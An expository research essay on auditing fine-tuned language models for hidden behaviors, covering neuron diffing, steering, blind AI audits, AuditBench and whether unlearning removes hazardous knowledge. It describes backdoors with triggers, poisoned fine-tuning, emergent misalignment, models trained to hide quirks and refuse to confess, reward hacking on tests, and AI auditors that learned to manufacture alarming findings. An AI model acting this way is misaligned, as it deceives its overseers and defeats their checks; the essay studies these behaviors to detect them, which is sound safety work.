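A steering experiment also needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length. Any large steering vector disrupts a model, and some disruptions will look like the intended effect. For example, if the goal is to stop a behavior, a vector that only impairs the model may also stop it. The Neuron Persona Library's method has no such comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 34,220 personas came from what the neurons represent rather than from the disruption any vector of that length would cause.

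In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They were concerned about people who download "abliterated" models, which someone has altered to remove the direction behind refusals. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names. Most come from individuals, any of whom could have added a backdoor while altering the model.

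Harabor and colleagues built one of their steering directions from the six generic questions in Anthropic's work on sleeper agents. Probes built from such questions had worked almost perfectly as detectors, but the steering direction worked no better than random ones. No single steering direction switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. The two projects used different models, so the probing and steering results don't directly contradict each other, but a direction can track a behavior closely without controlling it. The same could be true of a neuron chosen because it fires on the right texts.

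The damage was also easy to overlook. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers. A multiple-choice question may need only one token, and the model can get it right if the correct letter remains even slightly more likely than the other three. A written answer needs hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it, so a small disturbance has many chances to make the answer go wrong.

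A direction built from the trigger worked better than the one built from generic questions. But someone who has just downloaded a model would not know the trigger and would first have to find out what the fine-tuning had changed.

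## Finding what fine-tuning changed

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can often download its base version, the model before fine-tuning, too. Shone and Dunlap therefore compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of ordinary text. 凤凰网 writes, slightly more cautiously, that fine-tuning seems to do this. If they are right, an auditor can use neuron descriptions written for the base model to interpret the fine-tuned one.

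Shone and Dunlap tested model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. The main reason for doubt is that such flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

### Comparing two versions of a neuron

Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside a model but normally leaves its layout alone, so neuron 2760 in layer 28 of a fine-tuned Llama has an exact counterpart in the original. An experimenter can run both models on the same text and record what each neuron does on each token. If a and w are the activation and output vector in the base version, and a′ and w′ are those in the fine-tuned model, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream changes by

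a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The term (a′ − a)w comes from a change in the strength of the old output vector, and a′(w′ − w) comes from a change in the vector itself. If fine-tuning mostly reuses what neurons already do, the first term should account for most of the difference.

The next step is to rank the neurons by how much they changed. Ranking by activation alone can mislead, because output vectors differ in length. Here are three invented neurons whose output vectors stayed the same:

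| neuron | a (base) | a′ (fine-tuned) | a′ − a | length of w | size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| commas | 20.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Israel | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| recipes | −1.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The comma neuron had the largest change in activation but the smallest change in its effect on the residual stream. The experimenter then reads the neurons at the top of the list with the J-lens, using w for the Israel neuron, whose activation rose, and −w for the recipe neuron, whose activation fell. In this example, the readouts would suggest that the fine-tuning was related to Israeli food.

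A backdoor is harder to find this way, because the relevant neurons may change only when the trigger is present. Suppose a trigger appears in one passage out of a thousand and raises a neuron's activation by 5 in that passage. The average increase over all the passages is only 0.005, so a neuron whose activation rose by 0.05 in every passage would rank far higher. If no passage contains the trigger, the activations may not show the change. 凤凰网 describes a model trained to talk about Israeli dishes only in 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared.

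A model's weights stay the same whatever text it is reading, so an experimenter can measure how fine-tuning changed them without running the model. Fine-tuning may change a neuron's gate weights, input weights and output vector. If the gate weights changed a great deal, the output vector shows what the altered gate now controls. Shone and Dunlap therefore tried to build auditing methods that find the trained behavior from the weights.

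How well this works depends on which parts of the model the fine-tuning modified. Many people fine-tune with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. If the adapter applies only to the attention layers, every neuron keeps the same weights and behaves differently only because it receives a different residual stream. Comparing activations could then reveal changes that comparing neuron weights would miss.

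### Restoring neurons to their old values

A neuron can change a great deal during fine-tuning without causing the new behavior. It may be responding to a change in an earlier layer, or it may reflect the topic of the training examples rather than what the model learned to do. The experimenter has to intervene on the neuron to find out whether it causes the behavior.

One test is to run both models on the same tokens and replace the chosen neurons' activations in the fine-tuned model with those from the base model. If the behavior disappears, it depended on the changes in those neurons. The reverse test puts the fine-tuned activations into the base model. If the behavior appears, those changes are enough to produce it.

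Switching a neuron off by setting its activation to zero is a cruder test, because it removes the neuron's original function along with whatever fine-tuning added. A model with its Israel neurons switched off may stop recommending Israeli dishes only because it can no longer say much about Israel. Restoring the old values avoids this problem but requires the base version of the model.

Both tests need a comparison with other neurons. If restoring 50 chosen neurons stops a behavior, restoring 50 others that changed about as much should not stop it. The model should also still write coherently afterwards.

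### Three ways to give a model a known flaw

Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind three kinds of trained behavior: backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. How each kind is trained affects how much researchers can learn from it about neuron reuse.

An experimenter makes a backdoor by training a model on examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behavior. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that ordinary examples without the trigger can make the backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, roughly the same as before training. When they mixed in good examples with a normal instruction, so that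 only 20% of the examples were bad, the rate rose to 16% under the grading-script instruction and did not change under the normal one.

Shone and Dunlap's explanation is that when the trigger and the task always occur together, training tends to link the bad behavior to the task. Adding examples of the same task done properly without the trigger prevents this, so the model links the behavior to the trigger instead. Someone who checked the two sets of examples separately could therefore conclude that neither would do much harm, which is a good reason to inspect the finished model as well as its training data.

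Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured this in three models, one each for medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, with eight answers to each, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

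The researchers also took pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how much fine-tuning had shifted each model's preference toward the misaligned one. Although the medical model had written all of the answers, the finance model shifted toward the misaligned answer in all 50 of the main pairs and the sports model in 49. The three models evidently learned something similar, but their similar behavior could come from different neurons.

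In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a "teacher" model that loves cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to love cats too. This is a problem for researchers who want the student to learn a trait only from the content of the teacher's text. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave teachers and students different base models to avoid it.

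### Old functions, new connections

Subliminal learning offers the clearest argument for reuse. A model can't learn what a cat is from number sequences, so the student's concept of cats must come from its earlier training. Fine-tuning can only have changed how strongly, or when, the student uses that concept. It would be surprising if the student built new cat neurons from lists of numbers, though this doesn't prove that the same individual neurons are involved.

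The argument is also fairly strong for emergent misalignment. A model trained only on bad medical advice has seen no examples of bad advice on other subjects, so its wider misbehavior presumably draws on something it had already learned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports this. It found that models' activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned their answers would be afterwards.

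Backdoors are different because fine-tuning has to create at least the connection between trigger and behavior. A pretrained model may well have neurons for dates and for Israeli food, but pretraining wouldn't have linked the year 2027 to hummus. Fine-tuning may create that link using neurons that keep their old meanings.

The claim that fine-tuning reuses neurons is weaker than the claim that it creates nothing new, because a model could learn a new behavior, or a new false belief, by combining neurons whose output vectors have hardly changed. Shone and Dunlap's conclusion about reuse is compatible with this possibility.

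The neuron-by-neuron comparison could also miss a change that is spread thinly across many neurons. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the output vectors of 10,000 neurons by 0.001 each, all in the same new direction. If each neuron has an activation of 1, together they add a vector of length 10 in that direction. A single neuron whose output vector shifted by 1 would rank first on the list but add only a tenth as much. This kind of spread is quite possible with LoRA adapters. If an adapter of rank 16 applies to the MLP's output weights, all 14,336 output vectors in a layer can change, but only within the same 16 dimensions. It is then more natural to describe the change in terms of directions shared by many neurons than neuron by neuron.

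Evidence from other researchers mostly supports reuse. *H-Neurons* (2025) studied neurons associated with hallucination. Classifiers trained on these neurons in instruction-tuned models also worked on the pretrained models, and the neurons' weights changed very little during instruction tuning. This extends the evidence to a more ordinary kind of fine-tuning, since instruction tuning is much broader than the training behind a typical model organism. But the result shows that old neurons kept their function, which doesn't quite show that a new behavior uses them.

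*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that emergent misalignment occurs because narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training, so the model reverts to its earlier behavior. The researchers compared the probabilities that three models gave to a harmful answer. The pretrained model and the misaligned model both gave it a high probability, and the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower one. This is weak evidence on its own because the comparison used only one question and answer.

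The harmful behavior could come from pretraining under either erosion or reuse, but the neurons should change differently. If fine-tuning has eroded safety training, neuron activations should move back toward their values in the pretrained model, whereas if it has put an existing function to new use, some should go well beyond those values. Distinguishing the two requires the pretrained, instruction-tuned and fine-tuned models, because comparing only the last two shows that a neuron's activation has changed but not how it compares with its pretrained value.

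### Whether model organisms are too easy

The most serious objection to Shone and Dunlap's evidence is that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These included models of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and models that had learned false facts or a secret word.

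Their method used the residual stream rather than individual neurons. They ran each model and its base version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two models' residual streams in the middle layer. They then translated the average differences into words and also used them as steering vectors. For the model that had learned to love cats from numbers, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely words, although the text had nothing to do with cats.

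Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to each model and its base version. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, and for 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers suspected overfitting, meaning that the models had learned quirks of their training examples that don't help elsewhere. If every example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by giving words about baking a higher probability in every context. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations to the base model's values, but only along the direction of the average difference between the two. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions of ordinary text got better in two of them,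 as one would expect if the direction was a harmful leftover of training.

This makes a list of changed neurons harder to interpret. Some component must write the constant difference into the residual stream, and if neurons do so, they will rank high on any text. In a model trained on risky financial advice, for example, neurons for stocks and investing might be near the top. They would correctly indicate the topic of the training examples, but restoring them might only stop the model from bringing up stocks, leaving its bad advice on other subjects unchanged. Determining whether neurons contribute to the bad advice or only to the topic requires testing how restoring them affects the model's behavior.

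Broad fine-tuning leaves much less to find than narrow fine-tuning does. Minder and colleagues found few or no detectable traces in models fine-tuned for general chat, and weaker, partly detectable ones in models adapted to a specialist field. They also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data made the traces harder to read, even when there was only a tenth as much unrelated text as relevant data. When the amounts were equal, their agents no longer reliably identified even the general topic.

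Szablewski and colleagues found more mixed results. They trained 61 model organisms with seven methods, starting from two models of about 1 billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that most versions showed it about equally often. This made it unlikely that any remaining difference in readability came merely from some versions having a stronger quirk.

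Readability still varied widely with the training method, and the method that gave the most readable model for one quirk often didn't for another. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data also had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

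The strength of the behavior may partly explain this disagreement with Minder and colleagues. In their experiments, mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B, where the traces disappeared fastest. A weaker belief would presumably leave weaker traces whatever data it came from. Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength roughly constant, so their experiments are a better test of mixing itself, although they used only small models and harmless quirks.

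Two more realistic kinds of training usually made the quirks harder to find. One put the quirk into the data for a normal training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other trained a new model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models trained on another model's answers. The researchers suggest that the usual training examples are written in an unnatural style that leaves its own detectable trace in the model, whereas another model's answers read like ordinary output.

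Szablewski and colleagues tested the J-lens, among other tools, but applied it to differences in the whole residual stream, whereas Shone and Dunlap use it to read neurons. Their results therefore don't show how well a neuron-by-neuron comparison would do on the same models. But there is no clear reason why comparing neurons would avoid the problem. If a quirk changes the residual stream only slightly on the text being compared, the neurons behind it will be hard to pick out too, unless their changes cancel each other out in the residual stream. The obvious next experiment is to run the neuron comparison on these organisms, which are public.

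Another limit is that this approach needs a base version for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues found that having one generally made quirks easier to find, but they point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural counterpart. A developer could compare a finished model with its pretrained version, but the difference would include everything the model had learned since, from following instructions to refusing dangerous requests. Minder and colleagues tried this with ten combinations of model and false fact, and their agent did about as well as before. They take this as a sign that the traces of narrow training are artificially strong, because they stood out even among all the changes that had turned a pretrained model into a chatbot.

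## A blind audit of 68 fine-tuned models

An auditor who has the base version still has to work out from a list of changed neurons what the fine-tuning did. To test whether neurons help with this, Shone and Dunlap gave an AI auditor 68 fine-tuned models without telling it what the training was for. 凤凰网 reports that the auditor identified the hidden behavior in 40% of its audits when it could see only the models' outputs, and in 75% when it also had a steering tool and neuron readings.

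### The models and the auditor

Each of the 68 models used a LoRA adapter. Shone and Dunlap trained five of the adapters themselves and took the other 63 from public sources. Fifty-eight models had a hidden behavior, and ten were clean controls.

The behaviors differ in how easily they show up in conversation. Some adapters gave the model false facts, which come up only when someone raises the subject. Others taught it to reward hack, which it can do only on a task with a loophole. Still others made it assume that the user is male, or that the user is female. Either assumption might affect advice about clothes but not an answer about long division.

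The "Taboo" models are named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Each model hints at a secret word but never says it. A model whose word was "moon", for example, might keep mentioning tides and craters. An auditor could work out the word from these hints, but the model wouldn't confirm it. To choose good hints, however, the model must represent the word in some form, so a tool that reads its internals could find it.

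The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced on September 22 as the company's latest Opus-class model. It received a folder for each model and no information about the training. It audited each of the 58 models with hidden behaviors three times with each of three sets of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set. Opus 5.5 also judged its own answers by comparing them with descriptions of the actual training.

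### What steering and neurons each added

One set of tools gave the auditor only outputs. The next added steering along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and the last added neuron readings to both. The percentages below are rounded, so the counts could be off by one:

| tools | correct audits out of 174 | share |
|---|---|---|
| outputs | about 70 | 40% |
| outputs and steering | about 106 | 61% |
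| outputs, steering and neuron readings | about 130 | 75% |

A standard way to find the largest directions is to split the change that an adapter makes to a weight matrix into separate parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here r is the adapter's rank. Each part responds to one input direction, v, and adds to the output along another direction, u, with strength σ. If an adapter has three parts with strengths 5, 1 and 0.5, the first accounts for 25/26.25, or 95%, of the squared size of the change. Pushing the model along u₁ should exaggerate much of what the fine-tuning did. The formula doesn't determine which way to push, because reversing both u and v leaves ΔW the same, so an auditor should try both directions.

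Some evidence suggests that a few directions account for most of a hidden behavior. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolated planted behaviors by keeping only the largest part of each weight change.

Steering added about 36 correct audits and neurons about 24 more, so steering accounts for about 60% of the rise from 40% to 75%. The full rise therefore overstates the benefit of neurons. However, the cases left after steering were harder. Steering cut the failures from about 104 to 68, and neurons cut them from 68 to 44, so each removed about 35% of the remaining failures.

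None of the three sets had neuron readings without steering. If the two tools often reveal the same behaviors, neurons alone might have raised the score by much more than 14 points, and steering might have added little afterwards. Separating their effects properly would take a fourth set with only outputs and neuron readings.

凤凰网 also reports that, across all 68 models, the auditor with neurons did better on 31 and worse on one. The article does not name the other auditor, but it seems to be the one that saw only outputs, because the sentence comes right after the comparison of 40% with 75%.

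If "better" means more correct audits out of three, the arithmetic also suggests that the 31-to-1 result compares the auditor with neurons to the auditor with outputs alone. Doing better on 31 models means at least 31 extra correct audits, and doing worse on one loses at most three, so the net gain must be at least 28. But the auditor with neurons was ahead of the auditor with steering by only about 24 audits on the models with hidden behaviors, so several of the 31 would have to be clean models. It was ahead of the auditor with outputs alone by about 60, or roughly two audits for each of the 31 models, which is consistent with the result. The 31-to-1 result would then be evidence for steering and neurons together, not for neurons alone.

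### Accusing a clean model

凤凰网 gives no false-alarm rate for the ten clean models. The 31-to-1 result means that the auditor with neurons did worse on only one of the 68 models, which include the clean ones. If raising more false alarms on a clean model counts as doing worse, then the extra tools increased false alarms on at most one of the ten. Both auditors could still have wrongly flagged clean models often.

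Ten clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. An auditor that wrongly flagged a quarter of clean models would still clear all ten about once in 18 tries.

False alarms are a risk with AI auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for finding behaviors they had planted in models. Both times it learned to cheat, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. To keep false alarms low, they had to include models without planted behaviors in the training.

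In the blind audit, 85% of the models had a hidden behavior, so an auditor that flagged every model would usually have been right that there was one. But it would not have scored well, because it also had to identify the behavior.

### The model that waits for 2027

Reading the outputs more carefully would not have exposed the model that talks about Israeli food only when the year is 2027, because none of the audit prompts mentioned that year. To trigger the behavior, someone would have had to think of giving the model a date and then pick the right year.

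With neuron readings, however, the auditor got this model right in all three attempts. The training must have linked the year to the food in the adapter's weights. If that link runs through neurons that were already related to Israel or cooking, the J-lens readouts of the most changed neurons can reveal the topic even though the model never mentions it.

The topic should be easier to find this way than the trigger. A neuron that promotes the names of dishes would have those names at the top of its J-lens readout, but not the year. The auditor would have to look for the year in the neuron's gate and input weights, or in the passages that activate it most. Three correct answers are therefore more impressive if the judge required the year than if "talks about Israeli food" was enough. Steering would also tend to miss the trigger, because a push along u might make the model talk about the food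 without it but would bypass v, the part that depends on the input.

Reading weights can also miss every backdoor in a collection of models. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer received a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. On one collection of fine-tuned models, it flagged 40 of 47 with backdoors and none of 80 clean ones. On LoRA adapters, it flagged none of the 48 with backdoors. These adapters changed only the attention layers, so the MLP section of the summary was empty. When the reviewer instead received a page comparing outputs, it flagged 41 of the 48 adapters with backdoors and one of 48 clean ones.

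Comparing neurons by their weights alone would fail here too. The audit's result also depends on which model reads the summaries. A smaller open-weight model given the same summaries flagged nothing, whether or not the audited model had a backdoor.

### How far to trust 75%

Using Opus 5.5 as both auditor and judge is a weakness, because a model may be too lenient with reports whose reasoning resembles its own. This is probably a bigger problem for the 75% figure than for the differences between the tools, because the auditor was Opus 5.5 in every case and a lenient judge would tend to raise all three scores. The judge also had a description of the training, which left less room for subjective judgment. But a report that cites specific neurons may look better supported than one that doesn't, which could favor one set of tools. People could check for this by grading a sample of the reports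 without knowing which tools the auditor had used.

The number of models also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 68 models were independent and the tools made no difference, a result at least as lopsided as 31 to 1 in favor of neurons would occur about once in 130 million tries. But many of them belong to families. Taboo models may differ in little except the secret word, so a method that reveals one word will probably reveal others. If the 31 models came from only five families, the result would be more like winning five coin tosses in a row, which happens once in 32 tries. Repeated audits of one model aren't independent either. The 24 or so correct audits that neurons added could come from as few as eight models. Averaging within each family before averaging across families would give a more trustworthy score.

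All the hidden behaviors were planted, and the auditor could compare each model with its base version. Planted behaviors tend to leave clear traces, which help only an auditor that can look inside the model. The traces therefore probably raised the top score and widened the gap between the tools.

Pooling the findings from the three attempts on each model might also improve the blind audit's results without any new tool, if the attempts sometimes failed for different reasons. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI auditor that found one model's hidden goal in 13% of its attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, but running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

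### Sentences instead of word lists

A neuron reading is mostly a list of words, and the auditor has to guess how they fit together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that writes whole sentences about what a model is representing. It consists of two language models. The first takes a vector h from the residual stream and writes a description z. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error

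‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. A description earns a better reward the more of the vector the second model can recover from it. Both models start as copies of the one under study. Before the main training they practice on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which keeps the descriptions readable. The finished versions recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors.

This error doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true, and they often include false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred over several neighboring tokens were also more reliable. A word list is less likely to include invented details because it comes from multiplying a fixed vector by fixed matrices. But it can't express a relation between ideas,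 such as a model representing its grader as having a certain bias.

That ability mattered in an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on descriptions of 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, came from a fictitious Oxford study. The model had then learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

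The auditor could do this with the natural language autoencoder even without access to the training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. With an SAE, the auditor found a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea of reward-model bias, and the SAE did not reliably improve the success rate. The autoencoder mainly helped the auditor explain individual quirks, and didn't significantly increase the number found. Neuron readings might well have the same difficulty as the SAE here, since a list with "chocolate" at the top doesn't explain why the model puts chocolate in everything.

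Two of the researchers in this study graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions for the AI grader, Claude Opus 4.6, until its verdicts matched theirs, which made the grading more careful than an uncalibrated AI judge's would be. But the audit covered only one model, and the result depended on the layer. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never identified them as biases of reward models.

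Autoencoders also take a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the autoencoder's main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each vector then takes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether the method would detect something the model can't put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor. In a case like the 2027 model, it might be better to look at the neurons' gate weights.

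### Harder targets and better questions

The blind audit compared neurons with an auditor that saw outputs, but some ways of getting outputs are much better than others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for comparing auditing tools. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behavior from conversations that showed it, and others from documents that described it.

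They also trained the models not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that without this training, the models trained on documents admitted their behavior on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so on about 9%. The stricter of two methods reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus 5.5, and it could submit ten guesses for each model, so its scores can't be compared with those of the blind audit. The tools can still be compared with each other. When Haiku chatted with the models, it succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the models' internals. It had another language model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

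Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped mainly on the easiest targets, which were the models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stricter training, the tools did slightly worse than chatting alone.

This makes it doubtful that 40% is the most an auditor could get from outputs in the blind audit. One AuditBench behavior resembles the 2027 backdoor, in that the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that look inside the model helped find it. The auditor found it by getting the model to write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor tested how it treated them. On the models with the milder training against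 confession, this exposed the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts when the model was trained on documents and 14 of 16 when it was trained on conversations. The same method might have led the 2027 model to write a message containing the telltale date.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors often had good evidence but didn't reach the right answer. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. An SAE picked up features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In the blind audit, by contrast, the neuron readings did lead to more correct answers. It is unclear how much of that is due to the neurons and how much to a more capable auditor. Giving Opus 5.5 both neuron readings and SAE features on AuditBench's hardest models would help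 separate the two.

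## Whether unlearned models still hold the facts

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model lose something it learned in pretraining, such as how to break into a computer network. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public checkpoints (saved copies of models) trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

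Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests so that dangerous knowledge stays out of their answers, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusals. Leaving dangerous text out of the training data would help, but Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that filtering that much text and repeating pretraining is impractical. Unlearning takes much less compute, and if it really removed the knowledge, jailbreaks could not recover it.

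Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Had the true answer been 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the model's weights. After perfect unlearning, the weights should no longer depend on which answer was true:

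I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U(θ) is its weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Nobody can measure the mutual information directly for a real model, so researchers rely on tests.

### The usual test

Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The cybersecurity part, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 of these, with four options each. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, UC Berkeley, MIT and other institutions developed WMDP partly because earlier tests of hazardous abilities were private and narrow.

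The WMDP benchmark comes with a collection of text that an experimenter trains the model to forget. The experimenter then checks whether the model's score on the questions falls toward the 25% expected from guessing. The model should also keep its other abilities. For example, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its unlearning method, K-FADE, using MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which rates a model's replies out of 10. K-FADE lowered the WMDP scores a great deal and barely changed the other two scores.

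A score of 25% is actually too low a target. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers read 128 of the WMDP-cyber questions and judged that 20 of them tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, began with a score of 58%. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 108 hazardous questions and left it at 58% on the harmless ones, it would score

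(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

A model that scores 25% has therefore probably lost some harmless knowledge too, or has stopped using what it knows to choose an answer.

The second possibility is quite realistic. K-FADE and an older method, RMU (also called CUT), make models produce gibberish on a narrow range of texts, including some about hacking. A model in that state could do no better than guessing, even if its weights still contain the facts.

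A model can fail such questions even when it knows the answers and has had no unlearning. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-option test. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Suppressing a single feature related to refusal brought accuracy back to 93%.

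### Two ways to score the same question

Normally the experimenter shows the model a question with four lettered options and checks which letter it picks. Shone and Dunlap also scored the questions without the letters, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.

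Here is an invented example. The question is "What would you use to block unwanted network traffic?"

| answer | probability of the letter | probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A. a compiler | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B. a firewall | 0.24 | 0.060 |
| C. a spreadsheet | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| D. a debugger | 0.23 | 0.001 |

The model wrongly picks A, and its letter probabilities are so close together that the choice seems nearly random. But it gives the text "a firewall" 30 times the probability of any other answer. (The text probabilities add up to far less than 1 because the model could reply in many other ways.) To pick the right letter, a model has to identify the answer and then match it to its label. Unlearning can disrupt the matching and leave the association between blocking traffic and firewalls intact.

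Comparing texts has a problem of its own, which is that every extra token lowers the product. Suppose that answer B were "a firewall with suitable rules", and that the three added words had probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The probability of the whole text would drop to 0.0006, and B would fall to third place only because of its wording. A common correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

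score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The longer B then scores −1.48 and "a compiler" scores −3.11, so B is first again.

This correction can favor long answers too much. In "the Federal Bureau of Investigation", the last words are nearly certain given the first few, so they raise the answer's average whether or not it is right. Another approach is to divide each answer's probability by its probability without the question, which removes the advantage phrases get from being common. The choice of method can change which answer ranks first, so it could also change how many models appear to have kept their knowledge.

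### Fourteen of 23

When scored by answer letter, some of the 23 unlearned models had accuracy close to 25%, the level expected from guessing, so unlearning seemed to have worked. When scored on the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, according to 凤凰网.

Restricting the count to those questions makes sense, because unlearning can't remove facts the model never held. But some of the original model's correct answers must have been lucky. If a model scores 58% and picks at random whenever it lacks the fact, it holds the facts for 44% of the questions and gets another 14% right by chance, so about a quarter of its correct answers are luck. An unlearned model may well repeat many of those lucky answers, since it shares most of the original's tendencies, and they would look like facts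 that survived. Keeping only the questions that the original model gets right with the options in several orders would remove most of the lucky answers.

The harmless questions raise the bar as well. Imagine a model that has kept all its harmless knowledge and lost everything hazardous. Among the questions that the original answered correctly, it would get all the harmless ones right and about a quarter of the others. If the share of harmless questions is again 20 in 128, that comes to

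(20 + 0.25 × 108) / 128 ≈ 37%

The 14 models were above half, so harmless questions alone probably don't explain the result.

### From ranking first to knowing

A model could also rank the correct answer first because of how the answer is worded. People who write multiple-choice questions often make the correct option more careful or more specific than the others, and language models are good at detecting such patterns. The simplest control is to score the same four answers without the question. If the correct one still came first 45% of the time, a score of 55% with the question would show very little knowledge. A better control would be a similar model that had never read about the subject, though few such models exist.

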